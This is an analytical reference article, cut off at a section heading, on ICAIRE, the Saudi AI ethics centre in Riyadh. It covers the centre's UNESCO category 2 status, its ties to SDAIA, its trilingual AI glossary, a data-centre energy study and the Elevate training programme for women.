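# ICAIRE, the International Center for AI Research and Ethics in Riyadh

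## How ICAIRE was founded and what its UNESCO status means

The International Center for Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics (ICAIRE) is a Saudi-founded centre in Riyadh that supports AI research, promotes AI ethics, trains people and advises on policy. It works under the auspices of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO) but is legally separate from it. The Saudi Cabinet decided to create the centre in July 2023. Its board chairman is the president of the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), the government body that leads the country's work on AI. ICAIRE's projects include a training programme for women, an international AI olympiad for young people, and a glossary of AI terms in Arabic, English and French. In September 2026 it co-hosted UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI.

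ICAIRE exists to promote UNESCO's text on AI ethics, and its "category 2" status lets it use UNESCO's name.

### The Recommendation

ICAIRE names UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence as the basis of its programmes. UNESCO's General Conference, the assembly of its then 193 member states, adopted the text in November 2021. It starts from four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusion, and peaceful, just societies. Ten principles follow, including proportionality, safety, fairness, privacy, human oversight and transparency. The longest part sets out what governments should do in eleven policy areas. These include data policy and impact assessment, which almost any document on AI would cover, and culture, education and gender, which reflect UNESCO's remit.

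On state power, the Recommendation says that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour and then treating them better or worse in unrelated parts of life. The sentence has no exceptions, but it is not legally binding, because a UNESCO recommendation is not a treaty. Member states' only duties are to put the Recommendation before their national authorities and report from time to time on what they have done about it, and no court hears complaints under it.

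Saudi Gazette's *Riyadh's ICAIRE granted UNESCO Category 2 status* (2023) counts Saudi Arabia "among the pioneers in adopting" the Recommendation, a claim that recurs in Saudi coverage. The General Conference adopted the Recommendation for all members at once, so the phrase makes sense only if it refers to how early a country began applying it at home.

UNESCO has made two tools for that work. For the Readiness Assessment Methodology, a national team works with UNESCO to answer a long questionnaire about the country's laws, society, economy, research and education, and technical infrastructure. The resulting report covers where the country falls short and what it should do next. For the Ethical Impact Assessment, the people who build or buy a particular AI system, especially public agencies, answer questions about whom it might harm and how well it fits the Recommendation's principles. ICAIRE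 had held two sessions on the readiness methodology by February 2024, according to a speech by SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, reported in *Al-Ghamdi* (Gad, 2024).

### Category 2 status

UNESCO's category 1 institutes, such as the International Institute for Educational Planning in Paris, are legally part of UNESCO. A category 2 centre belongs to another body, usually the government of its host country, but UNESCO lets it use its name and includes it in its network. *Saudi cabinet approves ICAIRE statute*, published by Middle East AI News, reports that there are more than 100 category 2 centres.

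The basic rules are in UNESCO's *Integrated Comprehensive Strategy for Category 2 Institutes and Centres* (2016), an online copy of a text the General Conference approved in November 2013. Attached is a model agreement that UNESCO and each host government adapt to local law. ICAIRE's own agreement probably contains similar terms, though some may have been revised since.

Under the model agreement, the host government provides "all the resources, either financial or in kind" that the centre needs to function. UNESCO does not contribute to running costs, but it may lend experts or staff, and it may hire a centre to carry out part of UNESCO's own programme. Under the strategy, the host country or the centre also pays for the feasibility study before designation, the assessment before renewal and UNESCO's attendance at board meetings.

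Category 2 centres are "legally outside the Organization", and UNESCO accepts no responsibility for them, "managerial, financial or otherwise". So if a centre breaks a contract or runs up debts, its creditors have no claim on UNESCO.

In return for the use of its name, UNESCO gets a seat on the governing board as a full member. The board must meet at least once a year, and it appoints the director and approves the budget and the programme. UNESCO's representative can therefore see the accounts and the work plan, and the Director-General, who heads UNESCO, can ask for an extra meeting. Under the model agreement, the host government also has a seat, and other member states that have joined the centre may have one if they want it. The model agreement gives UNESCO's representative no veto.

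The centre may add "under the auspices of UNESCO" to its title and put the UNESCO logo on its letterhead, documents and web pages, subject to UNESCO's conditions. Under the strategy, UNESCO's quality review and approval apply to joint publications, so the logo on something the centre issues alone does not show that anyone at UNESCO checked it.

UNESCO oversees the centre mostly through reports. Every two years, the director sends UNESCO an account of how the centre has contributed to UNESCO's programme. UNESCO may evaluate the centre at any time and must review it before renewing the agreement. Under the evaluation clause in the model agreement, UNESCO checks whether the centre contributes significantly to UNESCO's objectives and whether its activities match those in the agreement. The clause does not commit UNESCO to examining the centre's independence from its own government.

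Either party may end the status by withdrawing from the agreement, without legal or financial penalty. UNESCO's decision to withdraw is made by its Executive Board, a smaller body of member states that meets between General Conferences. The Director-General can propose immediate termination if a party breaches the agreement. If funding stops, the host has six months to look for another source before the Director-General may propose cancelling the designation. Otherwise the agreement expires at the end of its term. The 2013 rules set a maximum of six years, renewable, but UNESCO seems to have lengthened this since. IHE Delft, a Dutch water institute with the same status, reports an eight-year extension.

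### From proposal to statute, 2022 to 2026

Saudi Arabia put its proposal to UNESCO in March 2022, with support from Kuwait and Oman, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia unveils International Center for AI Research and Ethics* (2023). For every such proposal, the Director-General carries out a feasibility study, the Executive Board makes a recommendation, and the General Conference decides.

UNESCO had followed this process once before for an AI centre, the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI) in Ljubljana. The draft resolution on IRCAI (UNESCO, 2019) lists the steps before the vote: a proposal from Slovenia, a technical mission in January 2019 to assess feasibility, and the Executive Board's recommendation that the General Conference approve the plan. The feasibility study for Riyadh is harder to trace. Data-Pop Alliance's *Feasibility Study for the Establishment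 of a Category 2 Center* describes a consultancy on a proposed category 2 centre for AI, which ended with a recommendation on whether UNESCO should grant the status. It doesn't give the country or the year, so it could concern Riyadh or another bid.

The Saudi Cabinet approved the creation of the centre on 25 July 2023 and gave it legal personality and "financial and administrative independence". (Arab News puts the crown prince's approval in June, but the July date is better supported, since Saudi Gazette gives it and the Saudi delegation at UNESCO used the same month.) Talks with UNESCO were still under way, and the government asked SDAIA to complete them and prepare the paperwork, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Seeks to Include AI Center under UNESCO* reported a week after the decision. The centre therefore existed in Saudi law before UNESCO had agreed to anything. The rules allow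 this because UNESCO can designate an existing institution or one still being set up.

ICAIRE was inaugurated before it had UNESCO status, which led to some odd wording in the Permanent Delegation of Saudi Arabia to UNESCO's *Speech by the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia at the 217th Executive Board* (2023). In that speech, given in October, the speaker announces that the Kingdom had "inaugurated" ICAIRE in July. Two sentences later, the speaker looks forward to a category 2 centre for AI in Riyadh, as though this were a second institution. It was presumably the same one.

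UNESCO's General Conference granted ICAIRE category 2 status in November 2023, at its 42nd session in Paris. Saudi Arabia's culture minister, Prince Badr bin Farhan, had announced the centre there on 11 November. Later Saudi accounts give the vote a larger meaning. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Cabinet Establishes Legal Framework for the International Center for AI Research* says member states chose Saudi Arabia "to lead the global AI ethics agenda". Resolutions on category 2 centres use much plainer language. The one UNESCO drafted for Ljubljana welcomed the proposal, approved the centre and authorised the Director-General to sign an agreement. The same article calls ICAIRE the first category 2 centre for AI ethics, which may well be right, though Ljubljana's centre for AI as a whole came four years earlier.

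The agreement dates from September 2024, on the first day of the third Global AI Summit in Riyadh. The parties are the Saudi government, UNESCO and ICAIRE. UNESCO's model agreement includes only UNESCO and the host government, as did its plan for Ljubljana. But UNESCO also signs with centres directly elsewhere, so ICAIRE's inclusion is less unusual than it looks. For example, a draft agreement with India on OceanExpert, a directory for marine scientists, refers to a separate memorandum between UNESCO and the Indian centre.

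Audrey Azoulay, then Director-General of UNESCO, signed the agreement for the organisation in Riyadh, and Alghamdi signed for the Saudi government. Al Riyadh Daily's *ICAIRE Classified as UNESCO Category 2 Center* identifies Alghamdi as both president of SDAIA and chairman of ICAIRE's board. Alghamdi therefore signed for the government while chairing the board of ICAIRE, another party to the agreement. The newspaper does not report who signed for ICAIRE or how long the agreement lasts. According to its outline of the agreement, ICAIRE is to continue regional and global work on research, awareness, policy and capacity-building.

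A month later, Saudi Arabia brought a draft resolution about ICAIRE to UNESCO's Executive Board. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia participates in UNESCO executive board meeting in Paris* (2024) reports that the country contributed significantly to the discussion, but it gives the delegation's account and doesn't say what the draft proposed.

The last step came in August 2026, when the Cabinet approved the centre's statute, three years after creating the centre and nearly two years after the agreement with UNESCO. The delay is a little puzzling, because under UNESCO's model agreement every centre should have a "constitutive act" that sets out its legal status and a governing structure in which UNESCO can take part. The Cabinet decision of 2023 may have served that purpose in the meantime. Middle East AI News, a newsletter written with the help of AI, calls the approval "a procedural step", which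 seems fair, because the centre had already been running programmes for some time.

### Mandate, money and leadership

The statute has 23 articles. According to MENA Startup Digest's *Saudi Arabia Publishes Statute for Riyadh-Based ICAIRE AI Center*, which draws on the Saudi financial news site Argaam, it gives ICAIRE four tasks:

- supporting AI research and development
- raising awareness of AI research and ethics and encouraging dialogue about them
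- building skills and capacity
- providing recommendations, which other descriptions of the centre specify as advice on AI policy

The list has barely changed since 2023, when Saudi Gazette described much the same work but put skills and policy advice under one heading and added a general duty to contribute to international efforts. Under the statute, ICAIRE's activities are to cover all UNESCO member states, and it may open branches inside and outside Saudi Arabia. It may also do technical consulting, publish research, join international organisations and make agreements with Saudi and foreign bodies, in line with the applicable procedures. The statute permits all of this, but that is not evidence that ICAIRE actually works in every member state.

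ICAIRE's board supervises the centre, sets its plans and internal rules, and monitors its finances, according to *تنظيم المركز الدولي لأبحاث وأخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي بالرياض*, a report on the statute from 14 August 2026 by the Arabic news site Akhbaar24. These powers match UNESCO's model fairly closely. How the board's seats are divided matters more for control, and MENA Startup Digest's summary does not cover it.

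Besides state funding, ICAIRE may accept donations, grants, bequests, gifts and endowments, and may charge fees for its services. Neither the centre nor the government appears to have published a budget, so the amount from each source is unclear. UNESCO's model agreement has a blank for the host government's total contribution, and if the parties kept that clause, the 2024 agreement contains a figure.

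ICAIRE's first recorded head was Abdulrahman Habib, a data scientist and former assistant professor at the University of North Texas. The profile *Abdulrahman Habib*, on the AI policy website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists Habib's earlier post as deputy research director at SDAIA, where Habib led the drafting of its AI ethics principles. By September 2026 Majid Alshehry had taken over. *«آيكير» لـ"الاقتصادية": تسارع الذكاء الاصطناعي لا يثير المخاوف* (2026), an interview in the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah, calls Alshehry "المدير العام المكلف", which usually means acting director general. ICAIRE's website gives the title as "Center Director". Neither source explains the change of director. Under UNESCO's rules, the board chooses a permanent director, and UNESCO's Director-General may be consulted.

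### How independent is ICAIRE of SDAIA?

The phrase "financial and administrative independence" appears in both the Cabinet decision of 2023 and the statute of 2026 on ICAIRE. Saudi decrees use this stock phrase for public bodies, including many government authorities. It means that the body has its own budget and staff and manages its own affairs, but not that it is free from government control.

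The claim holds up reasonably well in that legal sense. ICAIRE can sign contracts and receive money in its own name, and it is a party to the 2024 agreement. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026) lists it as a separate issuer, alongside Saudi Arabia and UNESCO, of the joint statement from the 2026 forum. When Alghamdi welcomed the statute, the Saudi daily Okaz described SDAIA as "cooperating" with the centre on its goals, which suggests a partnership.

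The claim of independence is much weaker as a description of who directs the centre. SDAIA's president chairs the board, SDAIA finished the negotiations with UNESCO, and the centre's first known head came from SDAIA's staff. In the OECD's database of national AI policies, the entry *The International Center for Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics (ICARE)* (2025) lists SDAIA as the responsible organisation, although it also contains the claim of independence. A national contact point, a government's representative to the database, added the entry, so Saudi officials probably see SDAIA as responsible for the centre. Economy Middle East presents ICAIRE as one of SDAIA's "most notable efforts" in AI ethics, and notes that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs SDAIA's board. The crown prince is also prime minister, and chaired the Cabinet session that approved ICAIRE's statute.

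ICAIRE is most likely a separate legal entity under SDAIA's leadership. Evidence against this would have to come from the board's composition. The chairman's other job would matter less if SDAIA and other ministries held a minority of the seats, or if outsiders chose the director.

None of this breaches UNESCO's rules. Under the strategy, a category 2 centre must be independent of UNESCO. It should also have "functional autonomy" in relation to the host state, but that state has a seat on the board and pays all the costs. In practice, UNESCO accepts centres that are part of a ministry. For example, the Indian centre in the OceanExpert draft, the Indian National Centre for Ocean Information Services, belongs to the Ministry of Earth Sciences. So a centre's UNESCO status doesn't show whether it would criticise its own government.

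IRCAI has the same UNESCO status as ICAIRE but a different kind of host. It too began as a government proposal, and its host, the Jožef Stefan Institute, is a public institute funded largely by the state. But the institute does scientific research, while SDAIA runs government data systems and promotes AI across the Saudi state. ICAIRE's chairman therefore also leads an agency whose own projects the Recommendation is supposed to guide. If ICAIRE ever assessed Saudi uses of AI against the Recommendation's line on mass surveillance, it would be assessing the agency its chairman leads, and perhaps the chairman's own work.

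UNESCO will have to formally evaluate the centre when its agreement comes up for renewal. The agreement was signed in September 2024, so renewal would fall around 2030 if the term is six years, or 2032 if it is eight. Under the model agreement, Saudi Arabia or ICAIRE would pay for the evaluation.

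## The trilingual glossary and ICAIRE's other publications

ICAIRE's best-known publication is the Data and Artificial Intelligence Glossary, an online reference with more than 1,200 terms in Arabic, English and French. SDAIA launched the first edition in March 2022, over a year before the Saudi Cabinet created ICAIRE, so the centre can take credit only for its later additions.

### Why Arabic needed standard terms

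Most AI terms start in English, and Arabic writers have often translated them differently. Alshehry and Alotaibi report in *Unifying data and AI terms for all* that a search of Arabic AI literature found at least seven translations of "agent". A reader who knows one of them may not recognise the others, and a search for one will miss articles that use the rest. Specialists outside the Arab world also disagree about what many of these terms mean, as Arab News notes in *Saudi data authority releases Arabic glossary of data, AI terms* (2022).

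Alshehry and Alotaibi both worked at SDAIA when they wrote the article, and Majid Alshehry appears to be the same person who now heads ICAIRE. SDAIA worked on the glossary with the King Salman Global Academy for Arabic Language, a Saudi state institution. The two had agreed in September 2021 to work together on Arabic content about AI, according to the academy's *King Salman Academy, SDAIA Sign MoU to Enrich AI Arabic Content* (2021). When the glossary came out six months later, Saudi Gazette's *SDAIA compiles largest glossary of data science and artificial intelligence terms* (2022) called it the largest of its kind, a claim that is hard to check.

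### How an entry is built

Each entry gives a term and a short definition in plain language. SDAIA's team first collected terms from more than 20 sources, including textbooks, industry glossaries and international standards, and drafted a simpler definition of each in English. Data and AI experts then checked the definitions for accuracy, and language experts checked the English. SDAIA and the academy translated the result into Arabic, avoiding literal or exotic translations and preferring common words.

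The glossary translates "agent" as *wakeel* (وكيل). In everyday and legal Arabic, a *wakeel* is someone who acts for another person, such as a representative with power of attorney. The word suits current AI agents, which make bookings, buy things or write code for a user. It suits the older textbook meaning less well, because that covers anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, whether or not it acts for anyone. The main alternatives have problems too. *Ameel*, for example, also means "customer" and is the usual computing term for the client in a client-server system.

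The legal overtone of *wakeel* matters a little because, under UNESCO's Recommendation, AI systems should not be given legal personality, and people or organisations must remain responsible for what the systems do. Unlike a human *wakeel*, an AI one can't be held to account in court. The translation doesn't contradict the Recommendation, but an Arabic reader could read more legal meaning into the word than an English reader would into "agent".

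"Bias" raises a different difficulty because it has two senses. In statistics it means a systematic error, which may harm nobody. In ethics it usually means unfair treatment, and the Recommendation deals with it mainly in that sense, under fairness and non-discrimination. SDAIA's separate reference guide to AI biases uses the Arabic word *tahayyuz* (تحيز), which ordinarily means taking sides. Okaz reported that the guide lists more than 100 biases that affect the accuracy and fairness of AI systems, so SDAIA uses the word for both senses. *Tahayyuz* is closer to the moral sense than "bias" is, so a definition has to make clear that a biased estimate need not involve prejudice.

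### What ICAIRE added

SDAIA was still updating the glossary under its own name in December 2024, when it added 100 terms, according to DataGuidance's *Saudi Arabia* (2024). A year later, ICAIRE announced an interactive edition to mark World Arabic Language Day on 18 December. Its partners were SDAIA, the King Salman academy and the Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO), an intergovernmental body with 53 member states. Users can browse the terms in all three languages, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ICAIRE Launches Data, AI Glossary to Mark World Arabic Language Day*.

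The addition of French is the biggest change from the 2022 edition, which had only Arabic and English. It makes the glossary more useful in North and West Africa, where many officials and researchers work in French. It's unclear whether ICAIRE, SDAIA or ICESCO did the French translation. The glossary has grown slowly, from just over 1,000 terms to just over 1,200 in about four years, even though large language models introduced much new vocabulary in that time.

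ICESCO (2026) announced in April that the same four partners would produce a third edition, for which they would review the existing definitions, add new terms, group entries by field of application and build an app. They planned to launch it at the Global AI Summit in Riyadh in September 2026. ICESCO also intends to submit the glossary to its Executive Council for approval by the member states. Approval would give the terms an official standing that online publication can't, but ministries and universities would still decide whether to use them.

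The partners describe the glossary as a way to unify terminology, but they don't appear to have published figures on its users or cost, or any check on whether Arabic writers have switched to its terms. This is the main gap in the evidence on the glossary. A fairly easy check would be to count how often *wakeel* and competing terms appear in Arabic AI articles before and after 2022.

The glossary has won ICAIRE one outside award, a certificate of excellence in the 2026 WSIS Prizes, as reported in Alriyadh Daily's *ICAIRE Wins WSIS 2026 Excellence Award for Trilingual AI and Data Terms*. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, runs the prizes every year and named them after the UN's World Summit on the Information Society. Organisations enter their own projects. In past rounds, an expert group drew up a shortlist, the public voted online, and the experts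 picked one winner per category from the projects with the most votes. Others near the top were recognised as "champions". A certificate of excellence may mean that the glossary was a champion and not a category winner. Either way, the award is modest evidence of quality, because online voting favours organisations that can ask many people to vote.

### The Glossary Challenge and outside tools

ICAIRE has also tried to get other people to build on the glossary. Its AI Glossary Challenge, hosted on the data-science competition site Kaggle, offered prizes to teams in three tracks, which Asharq Al-Awsat's *ICAIRE Launches Global ‘AI Glossary Challenge’ to Promote Responsible Innovation* sets out:

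- software that uses the glossary, such as governance dashboards or interfaces through which other programs can look up terms
- datasets about particular cultures, which are supposed to be of high quality and free of bias
- tools that detect "cultural hallucinations", meaning mistakes a language model makes about a cultural context

The cultural track is the most original of these. A model can write fluent Arabic and still get a local custom wrong, and a general accuracy test may miss the mistake. The rules and winners are not easy to find, and the launch announcement doesn't give the size of the prizes.

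At least two outside tools use the glossary. Both would fit the software track, though neither developer describes the tool as an entry. *Audit AI* combines 1,242 ICAIRE terms with a program that checks documents against four frameworks, including UNESCO's Recommendation and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST. When a user uploads a policy as a PDF, the program splits the text into passages, finds those relevant to each requirement, and uses a language model to score them. The site also has flashcards and a map of how the terms relate. Its developers promise that documents stay on the user's machine, but the program needs a key for NVIDIA's online service, so passages may well leave the machine during scoring.

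EthicalStack's *One ethical-AI toolkit, many surfaces* describes the other tool, a larger toolkit that includes a browser extension for highlighting glossary terms on any web page and showing their translations. The toolkit also turns the glossary into a test for language models. The model under test explains each term in Arabic, and a second model grades the explanation from 1 to 5 against ICAIRE's definition. This could show which models handle Arabic technical language badly. But the score measures agreement with the glossary, so a model could lose marks for a correct explanation that differs from ICAIRE's.

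EthicalStack's developer built the toolkit from ICAIRE's trilingual spreadsheet. Releasing the glossary in a form that programmers can reuse was sensible. These tools are better evidence of its usefulness than the launch coverage, but they don't show how many people use the glossary, and neither site reports any users of its own.

### The data-centre study

ICAIRE's most substantial research publication, by Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues (2025) in *AI and Energy*, examines how fast Saudi data centres might grow by 2030, how much power they would use, what they would emit, and whether they could compete on cost. Two of the four authors are ICAIRE fellows. The lead author works at the King Abdullah Petroleum Studies and Research Center (KAPSARC), a Saudi energy think tank, and the paper is part of a KAPSARC project on generative AI in the power sector.

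The demand estimate uses a short formula:

E = p × u × α × t / 1000

Here E is the electricity used in a year, in gigawatt-hours; p is the capacity of the computing equipment, in megawatts; u is the share of that capacity in use; and t is the 8,760 hours in a year. The symbol α stands for power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power a site draws divided by the power that reaches its computers. A PUE of 1.7 means cooling and other overheads add 70% to the computers' power use. For 2024, the formula gives 290.5 megawatts × 0.65 × 1.7 × 8,760 hours, or about 2.8 terawatt-hours.

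The study has three growth scenarios for 2030. One includes only ordinary data centres, the next adds confirmed AI projects, and the highest assumes that every announced AI mega-project is finished on time. The table gives the results with conventional cooling and a power supply based on oil and gas.

| Scenario | Capacity (MW) | Electricity (TWh a year) | Share of national demand | CO2 (million tonnes a year) |
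|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 290.5 | 2.8 | 0.85% | 1.6 |
| 2030, no AI expansion | 1,050 | 10.2 | 2.8% | 5.8 |
| 2030, moderate growth | 2,000 | 20.2 | 5.5% | 11.5 |
| 2030, high growth | 4,100 | 42.2 | 11.6% | 24.0 |

Alshehri and colleagues treat the high scenario as an upper limit and warn that some announced projects may never be built. They find that better cooling and design would cut electricity use by 13% in the two AI scenarios. They write that meeting the national target of 50% renewable power would cut emissions by roughly 68%.

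The 68% figure slightly overstates the effect of renewables. In the AI scenarios it also includes the effect of better cooling, and the cleaner power supply alone would cut emissions by about 63%. The calculation also assumes that if renewables make up half of generating capacity, they supply half of the electricity. Solar plants produce nothing at night, so their share of output is usually lower than their share of capacity, and actual emissions would probably be higher.

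The study calculates cost by dividing everything spent on a data centre over 15 years by all the computing it does, with later years discounted. The baseline result is $0.51 per billion billion operations. At low use the cost rises above $3.40, whereas doubling the electricity price adds only about 10%. The study concludes that Saudi policy should aim for efficient, heavily used data centres rather than even cheaper power. This seems sound, and it is interesting coming from an energy think tank in a country that advertises its cheap electricity.

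The claim that Saudi Arabia has a cost advantage is weaker. An earlier study by other researchers put the cost at $1.0 to $1.2 under higher electricity prices. With equally efficient chips, the Saudi figure comes to $1.07, just below the middle of that range. The baseline also uses the median efficiency from a list of chips that goes back to 2017, and the newest chip on the list does over 30 times as much computing per kilowatt. So the $0.51 figure is useful for comparing the effects of different factors but not as a price for a new data centre.

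At least one outside project, the anonymous *AI DC Calculator Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, takes its default PUE of 1.5 from the study. The paper is a narrow contribution to AI ethics, though. Emissions fall under the Recommendation's concern for the environment, but most of the policy advice is about making Saudi Arabia a competitive place to build data centres.

### How much research on AI ethics?

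ICAIRE has planned at least one larger work on AI ethics. In a call for contributors titled "Advancing AI Ethics Principles, Practices, and Pathways", it invited researchers and practitioners from different disciplines to write it together. The call appears on ICAIRE's *Newsroom* below an item with a November 2025 deadline, so it probably dates from 2025 or earlier. No resulting book or report seems to have appeared.

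Only one of the twelve stories in that newsroom, the one on the data-centre study, announces finished research. Four report visits by diplomats or journalists, and two report interviews with the centre's former head.

The website also has an AI Radar, a 3D display that sorts new AI and data technologies into those to use, try, assess or watch. Technology companies often publish charts like this to help staff choose software. The value of such a chart depends on who rates the technologies and on what evidence, and ICAIRE doesn't explain either on its home page. The short articles featured there introduce AI voice generation and AI-powered search, which are reasonable topics for public education, but they aren't original research.

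The public record shows one substantial research paper from ICAIRE, written jointly with KAPSARC and King Saud University, and no original study of AI ethics or AI safety. The record may be incomplete, because researchers often publish under a university's name. Marwa AlFattani, one of the centre's two authors on the data-centre study, also has peer-reviewed papers on AI and Arabic language technology from an earlier career. More research may come from the workshop at the 2026 forum. The organisers planned to publish selected papers in a special issue of the *Journal of AI for Sustainable Development* on 31 October, according to Alriyadh Daily's *ICAIRE Announces Call for Research Submissions for Global Forum on AI Ethics*. However, an open call mostly brings in work by researchers from elsewhere.

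## Training and outreach to Arab and developing countries

ICAIRE reaches far more people through training than through research. Its largest programme, Elevate, aims to train 25,000 women, mainly from developing countries, in AI by 2027. The centre has also held an olympiad for young people, meetings on AI ethics with specialists from seven Arab countries, and a workshop for journalists. It co-hosted a session with Kenya on a planned network of AI training centres.

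Nearly all the published evidence concerns activity, such as how many people signed up or attended. There is much less on results, meaning skills people gained, policies governments changed or institutions created. The best figure on results is for Elevate's first cohort, which SDAIA trained before ICAIRE had UNESCO status.

### Elevate's two cohorts

SDAIA and Google Cloud announced Elevate in September 2022, ten months before the Saudi Cabinet created ICAIRE. They planned to train more than 25,000 women in emerging markets over five years, according to Saudi Gazette's *SDAIA, Google Cloud launch ‘Elevate’ to empower 25,000 women in AI* (2022). The free four-month course was open to students and graduates with a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and prepared participants for jobs such as data engineer and machine-learning engineer.

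Google Cloud helped write the curriculum, and both it and SDAIA supplied mentors. SDAIA paid at least part of the cost, though neither partner seems to have published an amount. Google Cloud also had a commercial interest. One of its vice presidents, Greta Krupetsky, described Elevate as a way into training on the company's "products and solutions". This is normal for training by technology companies, but it means that students learn one supplier's tools.

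The first cohort started on 1 May 2023 and was due to finish on 30 August. It had 16 trainers from SDAIA and separate tracks for technical specialists and everyone else, according to Ajel News' *SDAIA Launches 1st Phase of ‘Elevate Program’ to Train 1,000 Women* (2023). SAMENA Daily's *SDAIA and Google Cloud continue "Elevate Program" to train 1,000 women* reports that the training took 340 hours and combined recorded lessons, live online classes, lab exercises and projects. A trainee who did all 340 hours would have averaged about 20 hours a week.

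According to official accounts, the trainees came from 28 countries. SAMENA Daily lists 29, perhaps because the official count leaves out Saudi Arabia. Twenty-three of the 29 are low- or middle-income countries, including Liberia, Lesotho, India and Brazil. SDAIA doesn't appear to have published the number of trainees from each country, so most of them could have been Saudi.

By the second cohort, ICAIRE was running Elevate, and Microsoft had replaced Google Cloud as the partner. Abdulrahman Habib, then the centre's head, announced the new phase at UNESCO's 2025 forum on AI ethics in Bangkok. Leaders MENA's *ICAIRE, Microsoft Launch 2nd Phase of ‘Elevate Initiative’ to Train 5,000 Women* reports that SDAIA sponsored the phase, which had places for 5,000 women. The course was much shorter, with 26 hours of teaching over six weeks.

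ICAIRE's ELEVATE programme dropped its requirement for a scientific background and opened its free online training to women from all educational backgrounds, according to the centre's press release on Zawya, *ELEVATE expands worldwide as ICAIRE aims to empower 25,000 women in AI*. The training covers machine learning, computer vision, cloud computing, data analysis and AI ethics. It is taught in English, which is a little surprising from a centre with a trilingual glossary, and must exclude some women in French-speaking Africa.

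Participants receive a certificate of attendance and can take Microsoft's Azure AI Fundamentals exam (AI-900) for free. This entry-level exam covers basic AI concepts and Microsoft's cloud services. Passing it doesn't qualify someone for the engineering jobs that the 2022 programme targeted.

A research and innovation council of the African Union helped ICAIRE recruit in Africa. It announced the course jointly with the centre and said the course would cover 61 countries, according to Science Africa's *AI Training*. The notice also mentions an exclusive offer for African women but does not explain it.

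The second cohort has five times as many places as the first but probably provides less training in total. At 340 hours each, 1,000 women would receive 340,000 hours of training, while 5,000 women at 26 hours each would receive 130,000. Even if the 340 hours covered both of the first cohort's tracks, at 170 hours each, the first total would still be larger.

### How close is Elevate to 25,000?

Sources differ on how many women were trained in the first cohort. The usual figure is 1,000, which appears in *Elevate*, ITU's page on the programme as a 2024 WSIS Prizes champion. That page names SDAIA as the responsible body and doesn't mention ICAIRE. The African Union notice says 1,000 women were both trained and certified, but a Saudi Gazette report on certificates that SDAIA awarded to women gives the number trained as 796.

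Most likely, about 1,000 women enrolled and 796 finished. SAMENA Daily reported about 300 specialists and 700 non-specialists while the course was still running, so its total can't be a count of graduates. Saudipedia's *Elevate Program* (2023), written just after the course ended, says only that the first phase "aimed to train" 1,000. If so, the completion rate was about 80%, which would be very good for such a long course, since free online courses often lose most of the people who sign up.

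The programme's distance from its target depends heavily on which figure one uses:

| What the figure counts | Women | Share of 25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First cohort, lower figure | 796 | 3.2% |
| First cohort, usual figure | 1,000 | 4% |
| Both cohorts, if 5,000 women finish the second | 5,796 to 6,000 | 23% to 24% |
| Participants "attracted" by March 2026 | 30,000 | 120% |

The 30,000 figure comes from a Saudi Press Agency story that APP published as *Int’l Women’s Day, UNESCO, ICAIRE champion female leadership in AI*, which also says the participants came from more than 100 countries. The figure probably counts registrations. ICAIRE's website still gives 25,000 as a target for 2027. If 30,000 women had completed the training, Elevate would have beaten that target more than a year early, and ICAIRE would surely have announced it.

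A registration figure shows demand for free AI training, but not how many women started the course, finished it, or passed the AI-900 exam. The number of passes would be the most useful figure, because Microsoft sets the exam, while a certificate of attendance shows only that someone was there. ICAIRE presumably knows at least how many exam vouchers it gave out.

Even if all 5,000 women in the second cohort finished, ICAIRE would still have to train about 19,000 more by the end of 2027 to reach its target of 25,000. That would take nearly four more cohorts of the same size. ICAIRE could conceivably manage this with a 26-hour online course, though it would have been far harder with the original 340-hour one. The target hasn't changed since 2022, but the course is now less than a tenth as long, so reaching 25,000 would provide much less training than SDAIA and Google Cloud first promised.

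Elevate's organisers don't appear to have published any follow-up of graduates, but other programmes have. FAIR Forward, a German-backed AI project, ran an AI bootcamp with Intel that had 180 graduates over three rounds, some of them in Rwanda. According to BMZ Digital's *New skill unlocked*, 65% of them completed a survey and gave interviews about how the training had affected them personally and professionally. Satisfied graduates may be more likely to reply, so this is imperfect evidence. Still, SDAIA could have asked its 796 graduates the same questions at little cost, and three years later many of them would know whether the course had helped them find work.

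Figures for ICAIRE's Elevate programme can also be confused with those for Microsoft Elevate, Microsoft's own global skills programme. In the United Arab Emirates alone, Microsoft (2025) planned to teach AI skills to more than 250,000 students and education staff and 55,000 government employees, none of whom count towards ICAIRE's target.

### The Riyadh AI olympiad

The International AI Olympiad took place in Riyadh in September 2024, in partnership with UNESCO and IRCAI, the Ljubljana centre. ICAIRE counted 90 participants from 25 countries and 44 winners. That is an average of between three and four participants per country, so countries probably sent small teams, as they do to the older science olympiads. The International Mathematical Olympiad also gives medals to about half its contestants, so "winners" here most likely means medallists.

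ICAIRE calls the contest "the world's first Olympiad dedicated to artificial intelligence". If that refers to when the contests took place, it is wrong, because the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a separate event with a similar name, held its first edition about a month earlier, in Burgas, Bulgaria, in August 2024. ICAIRE may be counting from when the organisers began planning, but it doesn't say so.

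The Bulgarian contest became annual and moved to Beijing in 2025. ICAIRE's website gives figures only for Riyadh in 2024, and it's unclear whether the centre has held a second edition. Its home page doesn't describe the tasks or name the 25 countries, so it's hard to tell how many participants came from developing countries. An olympiad mostly finds students who are already good at a subject, but it can raise skills more widely if countries set up training camps and national rounds to choose their teams. Such camps and rounds in the countries that went to Riyadh would be a sign of this wider effect.

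### Meetings with specialists from seven Arab countries

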